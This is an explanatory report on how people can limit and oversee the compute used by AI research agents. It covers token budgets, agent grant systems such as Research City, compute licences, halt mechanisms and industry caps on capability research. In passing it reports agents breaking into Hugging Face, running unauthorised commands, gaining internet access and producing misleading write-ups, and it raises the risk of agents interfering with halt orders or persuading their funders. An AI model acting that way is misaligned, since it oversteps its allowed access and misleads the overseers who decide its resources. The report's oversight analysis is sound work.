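The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how much agents gain from extra reasoning. In its *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25 percent. For cybersecurity, AISI estimated the length of task that each model completes 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the best current models, this time horizon rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million.

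Increasing the token budget 20-fold lengthened the horizon 7-fold. If the relationship is smooth in between, halving the budget would shorten the horizon by about 36 percent, and a tenfold cut would shorten it by about 78 percent. These rough figures cover only one kind of work, but they suggest that a limit on reasoning could considerably reduce what agents can do.

If a company kept the same token limit as its models improved, the limit would also hold back each new model more than the last. Over the past year, the time horizon of the best models grew about 60 percent faster when AISI measured it with a limit of 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million.

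The effect of a token limit depends heavily on the task and on where the limit falls. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software benchmark, going from about 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 points. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model's score had levelled off by 16,000 tokens. A limit in one of these flat ranges would barely lower an agent's score.

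AISI found that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work. On a broad exam of expert knowledge, a larger token budget added 15.5 points when the agent was told whether each answer was right, and 8.3 when it wasn't. In AI research, most of that feedback comes from experiments, so limiting only an agent's experiments would probably also make unlimited reasoning somewhat less useful to it.

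Even when agents can run experiments, the gains from more reasoning eventually shrink. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that agents' solutions kept improving from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, but by smaller and smaller amounts. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) tested agents on research into post-training. When the target was a set of school mathematics problems, about 90 percent of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget. On harder targets, agents mostly used extra tokens to refine their initial strategy and rarely found a better one.

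Each of these budgets applies to a single attempt by one agent or team of agents. A company that allows each agent 10 million tokens can still start a hundred agents, and AISI points out that several parallel attempts raise the chance that at least one succeeds. To limit the research, the company has to cap the total for all its agents, including any that other agents start.

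## What do humans still control when AI systems divide the compute?

A budget limits how much compute an agent can use, but AI can also influence how compute is divided. An AI system can write part of the scheduler, choose how to use a shared pool, or judge which other agents deserve a grant. People give up more of the decision at each step.

### AI improves the scheduler

Google runs its data centres with Borg, a system that assigns jobs to machines. Each job needs processor cores and memory, and a machine can run out of one while it has plenty of the other. The leftover capacity is stranded because no waiting job can use it.

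Suppose a job needs 4 cores and 16 gigabytes of memory. Machine A has 8 cores and 32 gigabytes free, and machine B has 16 cores and 20 gigabytes free. If the job goes to A, A has 4 cores and 16 gigabytes left, enough for another job of the same kind. If it goes to B, B has 12 cores left but only 4 gigabytes of memory, so most of those cores may stay idle.

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which Gemini models write and repeatedly revise programs, found a better rule for this choice (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). The system proposed short scoring functions, and a simulator based on Google's past workloads tested them. Google then deployed the best one across its data centres, where it recovers an average of 0.7 percent of the company's worldwide computing resources.

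This is a very limited kind of delegation. AI wrote the rule, but people chose what it should optimise and decided to deploy it. The rule affects where a job runs, while people still set the quotas and priorities. It is only a few lines long, so engineers can read it and predict what it will do. Partly for that reason, Google DeepMind preferred it to a neural network trained for the same task.

Even so, a more efficient scheduler frees compute that someone has to allocate. In the hypothetical 10,000-GPU cluster described earlier, a 0.7 percent gain would free 11,760 GPU-hours a week, enough for 183 modest experiments. If the scheduler lends out idle chips, agents may get most of those hours. The Borg rule deals with processor cores and memory, so the gain on a GPU cluster could be quite different.

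### Agents receive a pool to spend

Google DeepMind has apparently gone further with research on its next Gemini model. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute*, agents now control a share of the company's compute, and they decide which experiments to run, manage the budgets and do the work. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Gemini's development, discussed the change in an episode of the company's podcast released on November 19 (Google DeepMind, 2026).

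In Schock's slightly narrower account (*Deepmind*, 2026), agents direct part of the compute and plan and evaluate experiments with it. Both accounts are second-hand, and Schock relied on a summary by the news site The Decoder. They agree that agents direct some compute, but the difference matters because an agent that manages budgets might move compute between projects, while an agent that plans experiments might only use an allowance that a researcher gave it.

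Faisal points out that DeepMind has not disclosed how much compute the agents control or which experiments they may run. It is also unclear which decisions still need approval and how often people review the work. Going by Kavukcuoglu's remarks, the agents could be limited to starting 64-GPU-hour jobs on questions that researchers chose. They could equally be free to commit all of their chips, like the 720 in the invented example, to a single week-long run without asking.

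The safeguard he described is that DeepMind doesn't reward the content of the agents' reasoning during training. If it did, a model could learn to write reasoning that scores well while acting for other reasons. Unrewarded reasoning should be a better guide to what the agent intends, and people can then read a plan before the agent carries it out.

That helps only if a person or a monitoring program reads the plans and can refuse them. Anthropic's reviewers read only a tiny fraction of what its agents do. DeepMind may review a larger share, but it hasn't published a figure.

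DeepMind has some of the tools it would need. *How Google DeepMind Runs Agents at Scale* (Sawhney and Ballantyne, 2026) discusses quotas and tracing (recording the steps an agent takes). But the talk begins with a demonstration of agents building a game, so it is weak evidence about how the company manages its Gemini research.

### Agents compete for grants

AI agents can also judge which projects deserve compute. Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026) describe such a system, Research City, in *A Society of Researchers*. They built it at Transformer Lab in Canada, and about 10,000 agents have done research in it. A few hundred of these are principal investigators, which propose projects and keep the same identity and records across projects. Each belongs to a lab with a short mandate. When a principal investigator wins funding, it directs around a hundred other agents.

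All the experiments draw on one pool of credit, measured in dollars of compute. A human, whom Asaria and colleagues call the mayor, sets the size of the pool but doesn't assign work. Agents get credit from it in four steps:

1. The mayor issues a call for proposals, with a brief, a budget and a time horizon, to a chosen set of labs. The system reserves the budget from the pool.
2. Each principal investigator in those labs either proposes a project, with a method and a budget, or declines and explains why the work isn't worth doing.
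3. Three AI judges score each proposal separately. One considers whether the method supports the claim, another whether the work is worth its cost, and the third whether it is a bold bet worth making.
4. The highest-ranked proposals receive grants within the call's budget. Unspent credit returns to the pool.

No human needs to act between the opening of a call for proposals and the first results. Several calls have completed the process, producing about 150 proposals and a few dozen funded projects.

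The mayor has roughly the powers of someone who runs a grant programme at a science funder. They can decide to fund pretraining without knowing which method will get the money. The choice of method depends heavily on the judges. Suppose a safe proposal scores 80 for method, 78 for value and 50 for boldness, while a risky one scores 62, 66 and 85. If the system adds the scores, the risky proposal wins 213 to 208. Without the boldness judge, it loses 158 to 128. The mayor can therefore change what thousands of agents work on by adding or removing one judge, without reading any proposals.

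The boldness judge gave scores about 12 points lower than the other two judges. Asaria and colleagues don't know whether bold proposals were scarce or the judge was too harsh, and suggest rescoring the same proposals with a modified judge. If the scores are simply added, a harsh judge can change the ranking only if it is harsher on some proposals than on others.

Research City also funds sceptics, agents whose job is to propose replications and try to refute other labs' results. The sceptics don't exchange messages with the agents whose work they check. A lab that wins a grant to test a claim keeps its funding whether or not the claim holds up, so it has less reason to withhold a negative result.

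### What Research City tested

The first calls to the labs were for improvements to language model pretraining, with no technique specified. The labs settled on growth, a method that builds a model from a smaller trained one instead of from scratch.

One early lab found a small gain but couldn't tell whether the small model's training should count towards the compute used. Another found that similar results could look efficient or inefficient depending on how compute was counted. A third lab, which had not worked on the earlier paper, then proposed to rebuild the experiment and count the small model's training as part of the grown model's compute. It found that the grown model reached 17 percent lower perplexity than a model trained from scratch, meaning that it predicted text better. The lab estimated that growing the model saved about 30 percent of the compute needed to reach the same quality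 from scratch.

The gap was nearly a hundred times larger than the variation between three from-scratch runs, so luck is unlikely to explain it. But several labs tested whether growth still wins under this accounting, and they didn't all agree. The mayor has issued another call to settle the matter. The papers have had no external review.

If the 30 percent saving holds up, the same pool could support about 43 percent more training at that quality (1 ÷ 0.7). Agents can therefore increase what a pool achieves even if they can't enlarge it.

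The results don't show that competition for grants led the agents to the method, because Asaria and colleagues have not compared Research City with other ways of organising agents on the same amount of compute. One alternative is a planner, a single agent that assigns everyone's work. Another is a swarm, in which agents share resources with no formal organisation. Asaria and colleagues suspect that a planner would have had to know in advance that the accounting was the problem, but they haven't tested this. A swarm might also have found the method.

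Asaria and colleagues' main argument against leaving agents unorganised is that any large group of agents will organise itself somehow, so people should design the organisation. They base this on an incident in July 2026, when about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Within days, the agents had developed coordinators and a division of labour that nobody had designed. The incident is good evidence that agents can organise themselves, but one case can't show that they always will.

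Grant competitions among agents can also draw too many proposals, a problem human funders face less often. A person may spend weeks on an application, which limits how many they write, but an agent can produce one with very little effort. One small call in Research City drew almost a hundred proposals. Asaria and colleagues suggest application fees, limits for each lab or a quick first screening, but have not settled on any of these.

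### Why the pool is different

The mayor has four ways to influence the research. Agents could affect each of them, though not equally easily:

| The mayor's choice | What it covers | How agents could influence it |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | Topic, budget and time horizon | Their papers suggest what to fund next |
| Invitations | Which labs receive a call | Their records make some labs look more promising |
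| Review | The judges' instructions, and any human grading | They could write new instructions if asked to improve the judges |
| Pool | Total credit | They could persuade the mayor to add more |

The first three consist of text, and agents are good at rewriting text. If the mayor asked Research City to design better researchers, judges and tools, it could begin to improve its own institutions. Asaria and colleagues have not run such a call. They argue that agents still couldn't change the size of the compute pool, which makes it "the natural point of human control".

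But the balance is stored in a computer system, and it limits the agents only if that system prevents them from editing it or using chips without spending credit. In one Research City project, an agent listed the jobs running on the shared cluster, mistook another lab's experiment for its own earlier work and cited the results. The agent didn't obtain extra credit, but the designers had given the labs separate identities without separating the infrastructure they ran on.

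Asaria and colleagues also cite a simulation of markets in which AI agents could collude. Enforced rules reduced severe collusion from 50 percent of runs to 5.6 percent, while written instructions not to collude made no reliable difference. A company should therefore limit the compute pool with controls outside the agents, rather than rely on instructions to them.

### Compute by licence

*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) is about who should decide whether an agent gets compute at all. It presents a mathematical model for governing deployed agents, such as one that allocates a city's electricity. It also suggests that an AI lab could use a simpler version of the model as an internal checkpoint for a risky agent.

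In the full model, people whom the agent affects receive a special currency, which they can spend to authorise the agent or to halt it. The agent has none. For contributions *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, each side's support is:

support = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + …)²

This formula gives more weight to many small contributions than to one large one. If five supporters contribute 4 each, their contributions count as (5 × √4)², or 100. A single opponent's contribution of 36 counts as only 36. The agent gets its authorisation, although the opponent contributed more than the supporters' total of 20.

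Authorisation requires a minimum level of support and a sufficient margin over the opposition. The margin for starting an agent can be larger than the margin for letting it continue, which prevents it from switching on and off with every small change of opinion. Once the agent has passed, its compute is:

compute = min(safety ceiling, *f*(support − opposition))

Here, *f* rises with net support. Safety evaluators set the ceiling separately, and support cannot raise it. If the agent is outside its certified safety limits, it gets no compute.

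The decision takes the form of a compute licence, a digitally signed file that specifies the model, the budget, the period and the rules. The chip checks the licence locally and stops the agent when the budget runs out or the licence expires. Developers have only prototyped this kind of hardware. Whoever holds the signing key has the real authority, so a company that kept the key could ignore everyone else's vote.

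Chandra and colleagues limit their model to agents that meet certain conditions:

- the people affected form a group that someone can identify;
- the consequences are reversible;
- the agent needs more compute to have more effect;
- there are real disagreements about whether it should run;
- someone can verify the outcomes;
- the agent operates repeatedly, so people can reconsider its licence.

Chandra and colleagues consider shared scientific computing a good fit. Research on more capable AI models would meet some of their conditions, since it uses a lot of compute and continues for months. But a company can't easily take back a method once others have learned it, and the people affected include many outside the company. Chandra and colleagues also exclude cases of catastrophic or irreversible harm, where they say safety limits must take precedence. The internal checkpoint is therefore the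 more plausible use in frontier research, but it lacks most of the public participation that makes the full model appealing.

The model is a proposal supported by proofs. Chandra and colleagues prove that people the agent harms do best by spending only on the halt side, assuming that nobody can use fake identities and that a trusted process can determine who was harmed. Their main theorem about when the agent gets its licence also assumes that everyone knows how much everyone else stands to gain or lose. The proofs can't show that these assumptions hold inside a company.

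### Agents can influence the people who fund them

The hardest unsolved problem for Chandra and colleagues is that an agent could persuade the people who decide its budget. Suppose three people contribute 4 each in the agent's favour and one contributes 36 against. Both sides have a support of 36. If the agent persuades two more people to contribute 4 each, its support rises to 100 and it leads by 64.

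Research City's mayor wrote each new call in response to the labs' papers. This is sensible, and a human research manager would do much the same. But it means that agents in a research company would help determine what they get to do next through their accounts of their past work, without needing to campaign for votes.

Human control over compute can fail even if no agent is seeking power. The write-ups from Epoch AI's test of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 were misleading, and a manager who relied on them might have freely chosen to give both projects more compute.

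Chandra and colleagues suggest basing compensation for harm on verified outcomes instead of people's opinions, and having different people operate and govern an agent. They acknowledge that these measures don't solve the problem. In research, a locked test can verify that a method speeds up training, but it is much harder to verify in advance that the method should be developed. For that decision, managers may have to rely on arguments that agents helped to write.

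### Can people take the compute back?

OpenAI paused some of its research twice in 2026. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026) that the company announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning on August 18. OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

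OpenAI's pauses are evidence that people at a frontier company can stop valuable research and later restart it, and they are better evidence than any proposal. But the pauses were temporary and voluntary, so they are weaker evidence on whether a company could hold its agents to a smaller budget for a year while competitors continued. A company that stops one kind of work could also either leave the chips idle or give them to another project.

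OpenAI now has a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The 720 chips in the invented example would use 7 GPU-hours in 35 seconds, and 7,200 if nobody noticed a problem for ten hours overnight. Noticing the problem sooner would therefore limit wasted or harmful compute far more than making the halt faster.

Stopping an agent's output prevents it from requesting more work, but an experiment it has already started may keep running as a separate job. To stop all of these jobs, a company needs a record of which ones each agent started. It also has to prevent agents from interfering with the system that carries out a halt order, or the order won't be reliable. In July 2026, OpenAI agents ran unauthorised commands on the company's own research computers, according to an OpenAI account that Mowshowitz quoted in *AI #195* (2026).

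Chandra and colleagues recommend a pause followed by a review instead of an immediate, permanent shutdown, partly because someone could abuse an instant kill switch. A company can still stop an agent in seconds and then take several days to decide whether to resume it, if it has saved the agent's work.

A halt becomes more disruptive as researchers come to depend on agents. Executives will still be able to order one, but they will have a much stronger reason not to.

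### Knowing how agents spend the total

Humans can fairly easily keep formal authority over the total amount of compute, since one person can set the agents' quota and software can enforce it. It is harder to know how the agents use that compute, and people need to know this to judge whether to raise or lower the quota.

In Research City, a funded project involves around a hundred agents but shares only its original proposal and a final report with the rest of the system. The report gives the source of every number, so a reader can trace individual claims. But the mayor may still not understand the experiments the group abandoned, or why it chose one direction over another.

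Random checks would give people some independent knowledge of what the agents are running. Suppose agents run 1,890 experiments a week and a reviewer examines 50 of them, chosen at random. If 5 percent of the experiments have a serious problem that the reviewer would recognise, the reviewer has a 92 percent chance of finding at least one. If only 1 percent do, the chance is about 40 percent in one week and 87 percent over four. Reviewers should also check every very large job, because a random sample could easily miss a single experiment that used half the compute.

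People should carry out checks before they renew the agents' compute budget. If the budget expires every week, a manager has to decide each time whether to renew it, whereas a standing quota lets the agents continue until somebody objects. But weekly renewal gives the manager little more control than a standing quota if they read only the agents' own summary before approving it.

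## What would a cap on research compute achieve, and who would give up compute?

A manager who reviews the agents' compute budget every week still has to decide how large it should be. Some proposals limit compute for all capability research, some limit it only for the research agents, and others set a minimum for safety research.

A cap on capability research limits the compute a company may use to make its models more capable, whether people or agents do the work. This requires someone to sort research by purpose. Dean and Larsen would count any work that improves capabilities, including data generation, training runs and the internal inference that supports them.

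A cap on research agents is easier to check, because it depends on who started a job, not on what the job is for. Anthropic discussed such a limit in its September 2026 post, according to EconoTimes. But the cap leaves a large gap, because human researchers can take the compute that agents lose and run experiments that Claude proposed.

A minimum share of compute for safety research doesn't necessarily slow capability research. A company could reserve a tenth of its compute for safety research by taking all of it from what it uses to serve customers, without canceling any capability experiments.

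High enough minimums do work as a cap, though. The AI Futures Project, which also published Dean and Larsen's proposal, suggests in *How to pace the US frontier* that companies use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety research. That leaves 5 percent for capability research. The group assumes that the safety research would also help capabilities about as much as another 5 percent of compute would.

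To discourage companies from relabelling capability research as safety work, the group would make them publish their safety results and most of the code behind them. A company that hid capability research in its safety work would pay for all of it and share the benefits with its competitors. But companies might keep their best production code out of safety experiments to avoid leaking it, which would make the experiments less relevant. The group would therefore start with a minimum of about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm if companies spent all of it on capabilities.

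### OpenAI's 20 percent

In 2023, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a minimum amount of compute for safety research, but Kahn's sources said the team never got close to it. The team received only 1 to 2 percent of the company's compute, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a short summary of a New Yorker investigation. In May 2024, less than a year after the promise, OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into broader research, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Goldman (2024).

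Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the team's share would have shrunk. The promise covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which is a fixed amount. OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of that year. If that is roughly what the company had secured, a fifth was 0.04 gigawatts. This would have been 7 percent of OpenAI's capacity a year later and 2 percent at the end of 2025. (The amount would be larger if "secured" included chips on order.)

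A minimum or cap set as a share of a company's current compute grows with the company. This makes a safety minimum stronger but a cap on capability research weaker, and most proposals for a cap use a share.

### Dean and Larsen's reallocation

Dean and Larsen illustrate their cap with an invented company:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research, including customer work used for training | 66% | 20% |
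| Other work for customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research that doesn't improve capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The cap cuts capability research's share of compute by 46 percentage points, and 32 of those points go to customers. The company can sell that compute, so the cap costs it much less than leaving the chips idle would.

This assumes that customers want nearly three times as much compute and that the chips suit them. In share-offering documents that Gan (2026) quotes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Anthropic reports that demand has historically exceeded its capacity and describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool". But it also warns that it may be left with unsuitable infrastructure if its needs change.

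The example also starts with a larger share of compute going to capability research than some companies may have. Anthropic spent about half of its compute budget on research and development in the first half of 2026. A cut from 50 to 20 percent would be 2.5-fold, compared with 3.3-fold in the example.

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a slightly stricter cap of 15 percent from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable. They published the proposal quickly and aren't very confident in any of its details.

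Any such estimate depends on how long the explosion would otherwise take, how much research slows with less compute, and how fast the company's total compute grows, which is the easiest of the three to check.

### How growth erodes the cap

Cutting capability research from 66 to 20 percent of total compute reduces its compute by a factor of 3.3. If the total then grows *g*-fold a year, capability research regains its original amount of compute after 12 × log(3.3) ÷ log(*g*) months. That takes about 10 months at fourfold growth and about 13 at threefold growth.

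Those two rates are You's estimates of spending growth at Anthropic and OpenAI. Compute grows faster than spending when chips get cheaper, and more slowly when a shortage pushes prices up. Estimates of physical compute cover the whole world. Emberson estimates that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (*Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*). Li found 2.6-fold growth over a single year (*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*).

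| Yearly growth in total compute | Months to recover from a cut to 20% | Months to recover from a cut to 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold (Anthropic's spending) | 10 | 13 |
| 3.3-fold (world capacity since 2022) | 12 | 15 |
| 3-fold (OpenAI's spending) | 13 | 16 |
| 2.6-fold (world capacity in one year) | 15 | 19 |

For now, the faster rates are probably more accurate for the leading companies. Epoch AI expects these companies to keep adding compute faster than the rest of the world in 2026. Within a few years, though, they may use so much of the world's chip supply that chip production limits them too.

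The unit used to measure the cap also matters. Li found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year when its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, largely because newer chips suit that work better. A cap measured in H100-equivalents, which count raw operations, would miss much of that gain. Agents may also get better at choosing experiments. If their efficiency kept doubling every three months, as it has on TasteVal, and total compute grew fourfold a year, the two trends together would offset the cut to 20 percent in about three and a half months.

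With fourfold growth and a cap of 15 percent, a company's researchers always have the compute they would have had 13 months earlier without the cap. The cap therefore causes a lasting delay but doesn't stop research from speeding up again.

Slower growth in compute would have a more lasting effect than a one-time cut. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) compared models of different sizes in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. On logarithmic scales, the length of task a model could complete rose roughly in a straight line with its training compute. If that relationship holds, a one-time cut delays progress by a fixed number of months, while slower growth adds to the delay every year.

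### How long would the delay be?

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has built a model that can be used to check Dean and Larsen's estimate. It divides a company's compute between capability research, safety research and customers. The pace of capability research is:

pace = productivity × √(research share × total compute)

Because of the square root, halving the research share reduces the pace to 71 percent of its previous level. Greenblatt's formula gives a similar figure, 73 percent, for halving experiment compute.

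Gan's baseline begins when AI has fully automated software engineering and ends when it outperforms top experts at almost everything. This takes 18 months at full speed. Total compute doubles every six months, and by the end, better models make research ten times as productive for the same compute.

Suppose a company would reach some level of capability in month *t*₀ at full speed. If it cuts its research share at the start and keeps the new share, it reaches that level in month *t*, where:

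2^(*t*/12) = 1 + (2^(*t*₀/12) − 1) ÷ *m*

Here *m* is the square root of the ratio of the new share to the old one. If the company halves its research share, *m* is 0.71 and the 18-month period lengthens to 22.1 months. The delay is 4.1 months rather than 7.5 because compute keeps growing.

For a cut from 66 to 15 percent, *m* is 0.48 and the period takes 27.3 months, a delay of about 9 months. If compute grows 2.6-fold a year instead of fourfold, and the period at full speed is still 18 months, the delay is about 11 months. Under the equation, the delay can't exceed the time compute takes to grow back, however long the period lasts. At fourfold growth, that limit is 13 months.

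So Dean and Larsen's estimate of a year is plausible but slightly high for a company growing as fast as Anthropic. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Gan took the 18 months from the AI Futures Project's own example.

A larger problem is when the extra time arrives. The same equations show how long a company would spend in each half of the climb in capability:

| Limit on capability research | First half | Second half | Total |
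|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.1 months | 2.9 months | 18.0 months |
| Cut from 66% to 15% at the start | 23.6 | 3.7 | 27.3 |
| Same cut, made at the midpoint | 15.1 | 5.6 | 20.7 |
| No cut, but compute frozen at its starting amount | 24.1 | 7.6 | 31.7 |

The early cut adds 9 months overall but less than one month to the second half, where Gan assumes three-quarters of the danger lies. The AI Futures Project makes the same criticism of constant shares in general. It would prefer more time late in the process, when AI systems are more dangerous but could also help more with safety research.

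Dean and Larsen's start date of January 2027 makes this worse if the intelligence explosion is still far off. Members of the AI Futures Project have median forecasts between 2027 and 2030 for the full automation of software engineering. If the explosion would otherwise happen in 2029, most of the delay from the cap would come before the explosion began, so the dangerous period would start later but last about as long as it would without a cap.

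Freezing the amount of research compute delays the end by more than the cut to 15 percent does, and adds much more time to the second half. But research would then get almost none of the new chips, and by the end its share of the company's compute would have fallen from 66 percent to less than 2 percent. A company might accept that for a few months, but it would have little reason to keep buying chips at the same rate unless it could sell nearly all of the new compute.

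*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues for varying restrictions on research compute over time so that the slowdown comes when capabilities are most critical. The AI Futures Project similarly proposes that the government measure the best models' capabilities and adjust the required shares. Both approaches need good measurements and a regulator who can act quickly. In Gan's baseline, the second half takes less than three months, so a committee that meets every quarter could miss it.

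### Should customers or capability research pay?

Dean and Larsen take compute from capability research and give most of it to customers. Gan asks whether, if a regulator wants more safety research, the compute should come from customers or from capability research.

The company starts with 50 percent of its compute going to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. The regulator tries to make a catastrophe as unlikely as possible while limiting how much service customers lose. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay could let a competitor overtake the company.

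If customers give up compute, they get less service now, and capability research continues on schedule. If capability research gives up compute, safety researchers have more time to learn before each new level of capability arrives. But the company also spends longer at each dangerous level, and customers wait longer for better models. Customers may also wait longer for more compute, since Gan assumes that capability research eventually finishes and no longer needs its chips.

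Gan compares the two sources at a point where safety research already gets 14.8 percent. There, a small amount of compute taken from capability research reduces danger by 25 percent more than the same amount taken from customers. Whether that is worth it depends on what happens to the chips when capability research ends:

| Source of extra safety compute | Customer service lost per unit of compute | Danger removed per unit of service lost |
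|---|---|---|
| Customers | 39 | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if its chips can serve customers afterwards | 66 | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if its chips can't | 37 | 0.111 |

If customers can use all the freed chips, they lose a lot from delay, and taking compute from them causes a smaller loss than slowing research. If they can't use any, slowing research causes the smaller loss. The two losses are equal when customers would end up with 63.5 percent of all compute.

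Who should give up compute also depends on how much research already uses. If research has more than a 64 percent share, losing one percentage point barely slows it, so research should give up compute regardless of what happens to the freed chips. Gan thinks Anthropic is in this position because paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, but acknowledges that the remaining spending, at least 73 percent, includes free users and internal work. Downing's figures put research and development at about half, and at that share the answer still depends on what happens to the freed chips.

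Automation could reverse this conclusion again. The square root is an exponent of 0.5, and Gan finds that customers should always be the ones to give up compute if the exponent is above 0.85. The exponent could be close to 1 if agents do all the research labour and the cut also covers the compute they use to reason. Each percentage point of compute taken from research would then cause a longer delay, which is mostly a loss to customers in Gan's model but the purpose of the cap for Dean and Larsen.

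Even in the model, the cuts shouldn't all fall on customers. The less compute customers have left, the more they lose with each further cut. Once they have given up about 30 percent of the service they would otherwise have received during the 18 months, slowing research is a smaller loss than cutting their service further, even if they could use all the research chips later.

### The fall from 75 to 51 percent

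In Gan's baseline, more safety research reduces the probability of a catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI, from 75 to 51 percent. All the compute for the extra research is taken from customers, who lose 11.5 percent of their service over the 18 months, or about two months of average service. Capability research keeps its 50 percent share of compute, so none of the reduction in risk comes from slowing it.

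Timing accounts for part of the benefit. If the company gives safety research a constant 14.8 percent of compute, the probability falls only to 58 percent. It falls to 51 percent if safety research starts with more than a third of all compute and drops back to 5 percent by the midpoint. Early safety research reduces all the danger that follows, and customers lose less because the company has fewer chips and weaker models at that stage.

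These percentages follow from risks that Gan assumed, so they aren't a forecast. The 75 percent starting risk comes from the AI Futures Project, which made up its numbers "for the sake of example". In that example, strict safety rules lower the risk to 40 percent. Gan treats this drop as the effect of a 12-month pause during which safety research continues, and sets the productivity of safety research to match. Safety research therefore works well in the model partly because the inputs imply that it does. With a starting risk of 25 percent and a similar assumption about the pause, the same policy lowers the risk to 14 percent.

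Gan also assumes that the danger ends when capability research finishes, perhaps because very capable AI that is still under control can help with what comes next. In one test where the danger continues, devoting a constant share of compute to safety, with the same limit on lost service, leaves the probability of catastrophe at 99 percent.

Gan then asks how much a regulator loses by fixing the shares before knowing how well safety research works. If safety research doesn't also improve capabilities, the loss is at most 0.15 percentage points of extra risk. If it might, the loss can reach 5.9 points, because the regulator doesn't know how much safety research it can safely allow. In these tests, knowing whether safety research also improves capabilities helps the regulator much more than knowing how well it works.

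## Would a cap hold among competing companies?

If a company caps its capability research on its own, it gives an advantage to every competitor that doesn't. Under the square-root rule in Gan's model, a company that puts 66 percent of its compute into capability research does that research about 1.8 times as fast as an otherwise identical company that has cut its share to 20 percent. Executives who want a slowdown therefore have a reason to wait until their competitors agree to one, and a reason to break the agreement once it is made.

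### Two companies and one cap

Suppose companies A and B agree to a cap. Both fear an accident and so would prefer a slower race, but each would most like to be the only one still working at full speed. The table shows how each company would rate a week of each outcome, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with A's rating first.

| | B keeps the cap | B breaks the cap |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the cap | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
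| A breaks the cap | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If neither company can see what the other is doing, A scores one point more by breaking the cap, whatever B does. B is in the same position. So both break it and score 2 each, although they would have scored 3 each if both had kept it. This is a prisoner's dilemma. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) uses game theory to explain why a slowdown by one country alone would also fail.

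The result changes if each company can check whether the other is keeping to the cap. Suppose the cap is meant to last 52 weeks, and B will abandon it as soon as it learns that A has. A gains a point for each week it cheats in secret and loses a point for each week after B finds out, so A comes out ahead only if it can hide the cheating for more than 26 weeks. If B finds out after two weeks, A gains 2 points and loses 50.

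A larger potential gain from cheating makes the cap harder to maintain. If A thinks a secret lead could win it the whole market, it might value each week of successful cheating at 12 instead of 4. It would then need to hide the cheating for only a little over five weeks to come out ahead. A also has nothing to lose by cheating in the last two weeks, so a fixed end date encourages cheating just before it.

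All of this assumes that both companies prefer a shared cap to a race. If A's executives think the danger is small, they may prefer the race, and would then break the cap even if B could watch every chip. Only a penalty from outside, such as a large fine, would change their decision. With five leading developers instead of two, one such company could make the others abandon the cap.

### The slowdown calls and the lawsuit

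The AI Futures Project reports that in July 2026, over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support work on tools for pacing automated AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026).

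On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work didn't need to wait for one.

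US antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm an agreement does to competition against the good it does. A cartel usually restricts supply, but in Dean and Larsen's example a cap on capability research nearly triples the compute available to customers. However, the companies would also be agreeing to compete less on the quality of future models, and customers would wait longer for those models.

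### An exemption or guidance?

Congress could exempt some agreements from antitrust law, or the agencies that enforce it, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), could explain which agreements they would not challenge. The experts who addressed this in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance. One pointed out that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another worried that technology would soon make any rules Congress wrote obsolete, whereas agencies can withdraw bad guidance more easily.

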